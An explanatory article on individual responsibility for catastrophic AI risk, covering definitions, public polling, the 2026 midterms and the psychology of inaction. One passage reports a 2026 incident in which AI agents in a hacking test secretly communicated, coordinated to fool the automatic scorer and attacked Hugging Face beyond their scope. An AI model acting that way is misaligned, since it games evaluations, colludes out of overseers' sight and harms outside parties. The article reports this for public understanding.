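# Individual responsibility for catastrophic risk: how people turn their attention and careers to a major problem

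## What does it mean for one person to be responsible for a catastrophic risk?

Individual responsibility for a catastrophic risk covers what one person is obliged to do about it and what one person can usefully do. A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill or gravely harm a large share of the people alive, such as a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19. The most severe kind is an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid strike that left no survivors is an example.

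In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risks every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, a global catastrophic risk is one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk is one that could result in human extinction. The statute's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. In the assessment required by the act, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) included AI among six such threats.

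Philosophers tend to define existential risk more broadly than Congress did. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, included anything that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential, so a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count even if millions survived. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too early, since physics makes it inevitable eventually.

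Bostrom separates these cases from other disasters using an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because only the second would prevent all future human history. That ranking depends on how much weight one gives to people not yet born, and philosophers disagree about this. Someone who gives them no weight would still want very badly to prevent the war that kills 99%.

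### Whether AI belongs on the list

The argument for putting advanced AI on the list starts with AI companies' goal of building systems that match or beat people at most intellectual work, including AI research. If AI systems take over AI research, progress could outpace anyone's ability to understand or steer the results. People might then lose control of systems that pursue aims nobody intended, or a small group might use such systems to make weapons or take power. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a full version of this argument. Many of the field's leading figures take the danger seriously. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside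 pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's own AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although this was not part of the tasks OpenAI had given them.

The agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. A fault in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint efforts to fool the automatic scorer. The attack grew out of those efforts.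 As far as the investigators could tell, its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised it was out of scope. The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far more material than they could read, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

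It is hard to know how much can be learned about catastrophic risk from a break-in during a test. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot". Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path back, whereas the July attack wound down once many of the agents' runs had ended. They also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, but that judgment predates the attack because they used evidence published before December 2025.

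A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem with dates, since the 19 studies it graded cover models released only up to mid-2025. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence leans towards the risk being real but relies heavily on artificial set-ups. The rating gives no probability. Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe, so people have to decide what to do about the risk without knowing it.

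Other researchers think that talk of extinction is itself harmful. On the day the 2023 statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the statement misdirected attention. They wrote that AI was already causing concentrated harm, and they expected it to deepen inequality and help power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies limit people's freedom. Society could start working on those problems immediately. In their view, a runaway system would require a scientific advance that no one could anticipate, and long before then, people using AI carelessly or maliciously could do as much damage as a rogue system might. They also distrusted executives who warn of rogue AI and then propose rules for it, because those rules can protect the executives' own position. Lazar and colleagues wrote that executives who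 really believed extinction was near should shut down their data centres immediately.

The organisers of the statement had already granted part of this. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they wrote that present harms need attention too, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued for setting up institutions early, since the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19. Three years later, some parts of the objection hold up better than others. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the advance that no one could anticipate may be near, and the argument from urgency is much weaker. The signatories also partly answered the challenge about data centres by writing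 that competitors put each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The worry about power is as strong as before, because the people giving the warning still work for the firms that stand to gain. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. Anyone they persuade still has a major problem to work on, though a different one.

### Causing a harm and preventing one

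Being responsible for a catastrophic risk can mean having caused it or having a duty to help prevent the harm. A factory owner who poisons a river is responsible in the first sense, and the people downstream can demand repair or punishment. The second sense is called forward-looking responsibility, and a person can have it whether or not they caused the harm. For example, when a passenger collapses on a plane, most people would say that a doctor on board ought to help, even though the doctor did nothing to cause the collapse.

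People assign blame after an event, but after human extinction there would be nobody left to assign or receive it. So if individuals have any responsibility for existential risk worth discussing, most of it has to be forward-looking, meaning a duty to help prevent the catastrophe. Philosophers disagree about whether a person still has this duty when no single person can remove the risk. If the duty exists, what it requires depends a good deal on who the person is.

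Both senses of responsibility apply most plainly to the people who build the technology. If their systems cause a catastrophe, they will have helped to cause it, and they are also unusually well placed to prevent it. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is one example of builders trying to act on that responsibility. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, though they did not promise to stop work or slow down themselves. By early August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 names. Zvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a rough count from the day of publication, in which signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Such an early count is poor evidence of what other employees thought, because some will have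 disagreed with the letter and others may not have seen it yet.

People with relevant skills, such as security engineers, statisticians, lawyers, civil servants and people who can run an organisation, did not cause the risk and are in the doctor's position. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The estimate is loose and comes from a group that encourages people to take up such work, but even several times that number would be small for a problem of the alleged size. The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of what a few skilled outsiders can do. In six days on site, and with a great deal of help from software, three people established much of what the public knows about how the agents behaved.

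A legislator, a newspaper editor or a wealthy donor may lack the skill to test an AI model but have the influence to decide whether anyone else does. The 2023 statement drew on this kind of influence. Its signatories include Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, and Bill Gates, and the organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures shared the concern, so that others would find it easier to voice. Some names carry more weight than others. Fortune's (2026) report on *Pacing the Frontier* gave a total of more than 1,200 employees, then singled out senior people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

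The remaining group, ordinary citizens, includes nearly everyone. Bengio and colleagues list "developers, governments, communities, and individuals" as the people whose decisions will shape how AI develops, but they say much more about developers and governments. Lazar and colleagues give citizens a larger role by asking whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating such powerful systems at all, a question only citizens can settle. A citizen can vote, give money, write to a representative or learn enough to argue with friends, though each of these acts is tiny compared with the risk.

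The four groups overlap, and Amodei belongs to at least two. People also move between them. An accountant who retrains in AI policy goes from citizen to skilled worker, and others can then reasonably ask different things of them than before.

### Hamming's question

The best-known attempt to press this kind of responsibility on individuals concerned scientific research rather than catastrophe. The mathematician Richard Hamming described it in his talk *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986). At Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, he joined a group of chemists for lunch and asked them what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so, he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time later, he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and not likely to lead to anything important, and they did not welcome him after that.

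That autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, stopped Hamming in the hall and said the remark had got under his skin. He had spent the whole summer thinking about the important problems in his field. "I haven't changed my research," McCall said, but he thought the exercise was well worthwhile. A couple of months later McCall became head of his department, and he went on to join the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of the others at the table again, and he thought this was because they were unable to ask themselves the question.

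The story is poor evidence that the question changes careers, because it is one anecdote told by the man who asked the question. McCall might have risen anyway, and he kept doing the same research. The clearest change of direction in the talk is Hamming's own. He noticed that he was spending his weeks on something other than the work he believed was important, and asked himself, "why do I march in this direction?" He then set aside Friday afternoons to think about the larger problems of his field, and moved his work towards them. He admitted that people at the start of a career may have little choice over what they do.

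Hamming also said that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, a condition that people who repeat his question often drop. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important," he said. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and unlimited money. Hamming did not count these as important problems because nobody had a way to start on them.

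By that test, the size of a possible AI catastrophe doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for working on it. A chemist who looks hard at AI risk, finds nothing a chemist could do about it and goes back to chemistry has a good answer to Hamming's question. So does someone who sees a way to help but judges that enough people are already doing it. Whether an attack exists also varies from person to person and from year to year. Uuk and colleagues want more realistic tests of AI systems, which gives someone who can design experiments a way to contribute but gives most other people little to do. Hamming observed that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind without working on them, and drop everything else when a new idea gives them a way to attack one.

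His condition does not account for the fact that work on a catastrophic risk, unlike work on teleportation, may be urgent. If there is no reasonable attack on the risk yet, looking for one may be worth some people's time even if they are unlikely to find it.

McCall's summer shows how seriously someone can take a question without changing their work. One worried person can make a difference to a catastrophic risk only if three things happen. First, concern has to turn into attention, so that someone who tells a pollster that AI is frightening also thinks about it unprompted in an ordinary week. Attention then has to turn into commitment, meaning a change in what the person works on, votes for, funds or says in public. Finally, commitment has to have an effect, because a person can give up a good job for the sake of a risk without reducing the risk.

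## How wide is the gap between worry about AI and attention to it?

Most Americans say they worry about AI when pollsters ask about it, but almost none mention it when asked to name the country's biggest problem. These answers are compatible, because someone can worry about AI and still think another problem is bigger. People who argue about whether the public cares about AI often treat the answer to one question as if it answered the other.

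Agreement is the easiest thing to measure, because a pollster only has to name a worry and ask whether people share it. Ranking is a harder test, since people have to choose the issue over others, and naming the issue without being given a list is harder still. Ranking and unprompted naming both measure issue salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how highly people place it against others. Action is separate from salience, and an opinion poll can measure it only by asking people what they have done.

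### Agreeing with a worry

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. A question worded like that is easy to agree with, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can sensibly be very concerned. Far fewer people think extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a figure of 27%, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June.

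Questions about the pace of AI are vaguer. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same figure, 63%, from a survey on 17–23 February, with another 16% unsure.

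About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). This answer is closer to fear of catastrophe, but someone could also give it because a computer had denied their insurance claim.

Agreement also depends on what the question mentions. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, reports a March 2026 poll that asked people whether they were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year. It found that 52% were concerned, and 56% were when the question specified losing the job because of AI. Anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job, so the second figure should not be higher. The difference is only four points, but it suggests that mentioning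 AI produced some of the concern.

### Ranking it and naming it

AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues when Blue Rose Research surveyed 8,559 people through online panels on 22–25 January, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a September report for the polling project Navigator Research, found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December, but still far behind the cost of living and jobs.

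The Argument's poll asked the same voters for their view of extinction and their top two issues. Only 6% put AI in their top two, and Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out. By subtraction, about 2% held both views. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top issues, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Because these figures are rounded, the real difference could be larger or even reversed. Still, voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to call it a top issue.

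The best-known unprompted measure comes from Gallup (2026), whose interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and record whatever people say, even if they give more than one answer. The July round reached 1,200 adults by telephone. Gallup's published categories don't include AI, and the nearest is "advancement of computers/technology". The table shows selected answers from 2026, taken from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

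| Answer | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, poor leadership | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| High cost of living, inflation | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| Immigration | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| War in general, fear of war | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Unemployment, jobs | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Environment, pollution, climate change | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Advancement of computers/technology | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% |
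| Cancer, diseases, viruses | none | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

The technology category is only a proxy for AI. It could include people angry about smartphones, and it could miss people who said AI would take their job, if Gallup counted them under unemployment. The second error can't be very large, because even if every September answer about unemployment was about AI, the total would be only about 2%.

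The 99% of Americans who didn't name AI are not necessarily indifferent to it. A low score on this question is good evidence that people don't have a risk at the front of their minds, but weak evidence that they think it is small. The question asks about problems facing the country today, which favours troubles that people already have, and even the most common answer reached only 30%. Americans also rarely name pandemics or nuclear war, which the 2023 statement on extinction put alongside AI. In September, diseases of every kind got less than half a percent, and war in general got 2%.

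The evidence from other countries is thinner and older. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found that the economy, work, governance and safety came top. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Americans put politics first, as did people in only eight other countries. AI was not among the leading concerns worldwide, but the poll doesn't show how many people outside the United States would say they were worried about AI if asked.

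### Which worry people have in mind

Polls about "AI" cover several worries, and catastrophe gets less attention than the others. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the Fortune report, said his biggest concern was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but said he didn't know where AI was "going to land".

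Worry about jobs is growing. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported in September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Many more people worry about other people's jobs. In the Blue Rose Research slides, 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

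Data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, have become the most visible target of public opposition. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed one near them, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, found 49% opposed. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) put opposition at 65% in a March poll by Quinnipiac, in which people mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. None of these main reasons concerns extinction, and all of them would apply to a data centre that didn't run AI.

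People who worry that AI will harm humanity don't all fear the same thing. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Someone who mainly fears misuse might well support different policies, or go into a different line of work, from someone who fears losing control of AI.

### The 2026 midterms

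The congressional and state elections of 3 November were the first large test of whether any of this concern would affect how people voted. Candidates clearly thought it might. Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*, summarising a Washington Post analysis, says that in 40% of races candidates listed AI and data centres as an issue on their websites. The subject came up more often than Israel, manufacturing or race, and slightly less often than guns. Democrats were more likely to write about data centres, jobs and children's safety, and Republicans about China and national security. Gizmodo did not list loss of control or extinction among the subtopics, though some candidates who wrote about "broad AI harms" may have meant them.

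How much AI mattered to voters depends on the question they were asked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters AI data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. It also cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% called data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last, at 1%, in a list of things that drove people's votes, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

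These results are compatible because agreeing that an issue matters is different from ranking it above others. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Voters can call data centres a major factor without ranking them above anything else, so that question works much like asking whether people are concerned.

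Reason argues that the 3% understates the importance of data centres. Nobody would have named them in 2024, and voters' main complaint is that they could raise electricity prices, so some of the anger probably shows up in polls as concern about the cost of living. That is plausible, but the hidden concern would then be about electricity bills, which is not evidence that many voters were privately worried about extinction. Reason also concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres.

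### What people have done

There seems to be no published survey of how many Americans have given money, contacted a representative or changed jobs because of AI risk. The midterm results are the closest substitute. Americans voted directly on data centres in 41 local contests, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres also won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But so many other things were going against Republicans that it is hard to say how much their stance on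 data centres helped these Democrats.

Voting on a local measure is a form of action, but it takes very little effort for someone already at the polling station, and voters don't have to explain their choice. Some people may have voted against a data centre because they were afraid of AI itself. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thinks broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. The vote count doesn't distinguish these motives from a dislike of higher bills.

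Money also went to the opposing side. According to Mills, the political network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its funders include Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, who helped to found OpenAI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups like it struggled to turn their spending into victories. Few of the people who worry about AI seem to be avoiding it. Boudreau found that Americans' opinion of AI had dropped sharply between December and September, yet a majority said they used it at least once a day. The two can be consistent, since one person's boycott would do little to reduce the risk.

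### Whether the gap is closing

Agreement has little room left to grow and doesn't seem to be growing much. The share of respondents who think AI is moving too fast was 63% in February and 64% in September. The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in the September Quinnipiac University Poll, barely changed since March.

AI's ranking is rising from a low base. Boudreau's figure more than doubled in nine months, and the January slides had already shown AI climbing faster than any other issue. The gap is closing to that extent. But the 16% who call AI a policy priority include people worried about jobs and electricity, and opposition to local data centres jumped over the same nine months, so fear of catastrophe may explain little or none of the rise.

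Unprompted mentions have barely moved. The technology category in Gallup's table reached 1% in April, fell back to under half a percent by July, and returned to 1% in August and September. In a sample of 1,200 people, 1% is about a dozen, so a change of that size could easily be chance. Action is even harder to judge, because the ballot measures concerned data centres and there is no earlier count of donations, letters or career changes to compare with.

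The best estimate for catastrophic risk is still from The Argument's early-summer poll, in which about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not count it among their top two issues. The poll came before the July attack on Hugging Face and the peak of the election campaign. Asking the same two questions again would show whether either event changed voters' answers.

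## Why do people who are worried not act?

Most explanations of why worried people do nothing about AI risk come from research on other subjects, including dying birds, smoke in a waiting room and climate change. Researchers have tested only a few of them on AI or on human extinction in general. Some of the explanations imply that people are making a mistake, for example by failing to grasp how large a disaster would be. Others are reasons a sensible person could give for attending to something else.

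### Insensitivity to scale

A disaster that kills a million people is a thousand times larger than one that kills a thousand, but hardly anyone feels a thousand times worse about it. Researchers call this scope insensitivity. If it is strong enough, a risk to everyone alive will feel much like a risk to a single city, and will get about as much attention.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1991 survey in which the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much their households would pay, through higher prices, to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. About 400 people read each of three versions of the questionnaire, in which wire netting over the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. After the researchers removed unusable answers, the average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in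 all three versions.

Economists who use such surveys agree that these results occur but dispute the cause. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blamed poor survey design. For instance, people may doubt that the netting would ever go up, or may treat a small project as a symbol of a larger one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had famously reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than the fish in one small area, but when Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph, the difference was about 50%. Both sides had something at stake, since Desvousges had testified for oil and chemical companies that stood to pay damages based on such surveys, and Carson had helped develop the method. A later survey about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, reported in *Diagnosing insensitivity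 to scope in contingent valuation*, gave an ambiguous result in its main analysis.

The psychologist Paul Slovic applied a similar idea to human deaths. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, he argued that large death tolls are dry statistics that produce little feeling and so little motive to act. He calls this psychic numbing. An earlier paper, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997), found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk overall.

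Attempts to replicate that finding have had mixed results. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 4,799 people in all. One experiment replicated twice. The other gave the opposite result three times, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk. The replication evidence is weaker for the related claim that people give more to one identified victim than to a statistic. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat a well-known experiment on this claim, and it found no effect. A recent brain-imaging study, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, does support Slovic, but it had only 25 participants. Their brain responses rose with the amount of money at risk but fell as the number of lives at risk in their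 own country grew.

None of these experiments was about AI. Scope insensitivity would also explain only part of the gap, because it predicts that people do about as much for a huge problem as for a moderate one. Most of the shoppers in Georgia offered to pay something for the birds, but most people who worry about AI don't seem to do anything.

### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave people a version of Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% chose the second difference, as Parfit did.

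Other participants got altered versions of the question, and their answers suggest why. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. It was 50% when the researchers reminded people that humanity could have a long future, and 77% when they described that future as a utopia. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and give little thought to the future that extinction would prevent.

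When the same team repeated the experiment with Americans, 19% chose the second difference without prompting and 67% did after reading about the utopia, but the sterilisation version no longer had a clear effect. Oxford students followed the same pattern, at 37% and 77%. The main finding is solid, but it explains why most people disagree with Parfit, not why they do nothing, because someone who thinks that killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone still has strong reason to prevent both.

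In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how likely human extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30% in the United States, and 15% and 40% in China. By their own standards, most people in both countries thought extinction was too unlikely to be the highest priority.

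Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that standard. They asked some of a new group of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk to a city of one million, which makes a risk to the whole species look much larger by comparison. The median likelihood people required fell from 20% to 9.5%. However, when the same people divided limited resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare and homelessness, their answers hardly changed. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the chance of a disaster by its size didn't change people's priorities either.

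These results count against the idea that people neglect extinction because they get the arithmetic wrong. Correcting the arithmetic changed the number they gave but not their priorities. The 5% estimate may not mean much anyway. Coleman and colleagues note that when an earlier study asked when humanity would go extinct, only 3.1% of participants gave a time within 100 years. The questions also covered extinction from any cause, and people might answer differently about AI.

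### A threat that feels remote

Campaigners have tested messages about AI itself. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried several themes on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people involved.

Three psychological reasons have been proposed for why talk of extinction doesn't mobilise people. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and they struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. A parent, for example, can picture a chatbot harming a teenager much more easily than an AI takeover. The message test supports the claim that talk of extinction doesn't mobilise people, but it can't show which of these reasons is responsible, if any.

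The first reason depends on terror management theory, which holds that people cling to their existing worldview when reminded of death. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known effects. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which drew enormous attention to nuclear war by showing people dying. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, the lack of precedent matters more than the fear of death, and events like the attack on Hugging Face might gradually make the danger easier to imagine.

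### A finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one worry grows, others shrink. She drew on work with farmers in Argentina, who worried less about one risk as they worried more about another, even though the first risk hadn't changed. If she is right, a voter who is anxious about rent and war may have no worry left for AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had declined. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, looked at several countries and found that people who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about the climate too. But people talked less about the climate as they talked more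 about the virus, so attention may be limited in the way Weber described even if worry isn't. That would fit the polls in which people readily say AI worries them but seldom name it unprompted.

The closest test on AI examined whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, as critics such as Lazar and colleagues had argued. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, read about AI's benefits, or read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was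 and how much it would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this difference was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third experiment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as refuting the distraction claim.

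The experiment refutes one version of the claim. Having people read five headlines can't show what happens over several years to a legislature's timetable or a foundation's budget, which are limited in a way that a survey answer isn't. The experiment also tested whether fear of extinction crowds out worry about present harms, but Weber's theory would explain inaction on catastrophic risk only if present worries crowded out the fear of extinction.

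### Waiting for someone else to react

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which male students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, only 10% did. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of groups. Students who didn't report the smoke generally said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire, and suggested steam or the air conditioning as the cause.

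Each student took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It is one cause of the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help when other people are present. Another cause is that people feel less responsible when more of them share the responsibility.

Laboratory studies have supported the bystander effect. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found the effect overall, though it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. But in 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues published an analysis of CCTV footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during 91% of them, and someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were there. These findings can both be true, because a crowd can contain at least one helper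 even if each person in it is less likely to help. One helper may be enough to stop a fight, but whether a problem that needs thousands of workers gets them depends on how likely each person is to join.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm warns people of a possible fire and also lets them all know at once that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He thought each warning sign would be open to dispute, so people waiting for a signal that it was acceptable to worry would never get one.

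This is an analogy, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on AI. Some of what has happened since counts against it. The 2023 statement on extinction was close to an alarm, and most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned. If people had held back only because they thought nobody else was worried, more of them should have acted by now. Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that the students in the smoke judged by what the others did, and that someone who knows most of their neighbours worry about AI still sees them going to work as usual.

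### One person among millions

Perceived efficacy is a person's belief that their own action would help. Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how much various groups could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On average, respondents rated governments highest, at 5.78, and typical citizens lowest, at 3.04. Companies averaged 4.87 and influential individuals 3.89.

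In a separate survey, 92% of participants said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. They just didn't expect much from people like themselves. This low expectation is one of the few explanations for inaction that researchers have measured for extinction risk, although not for AI in particular. Coleman and colleagues did not test whether people with a low opinion of their own influence were also less likely to act, so the link is plausible but not established. A low rating may also be accurate, since one citizen among hundreds of millions usually has very little influence over a global risk.

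Free riding is a different problem, in which a person thinks that joining in would help but leaves the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson explained it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a large group cleans up the air, everybody breathes it, including those who did nothing. Each person therefore does better by not contributing, and the group does too little unless it can compel its members or offer them something that only contributors receive. Schubert and colleagues mention the same argument about catastrophic risk, since nobody can exclude free riders from the benefits of a safer world.

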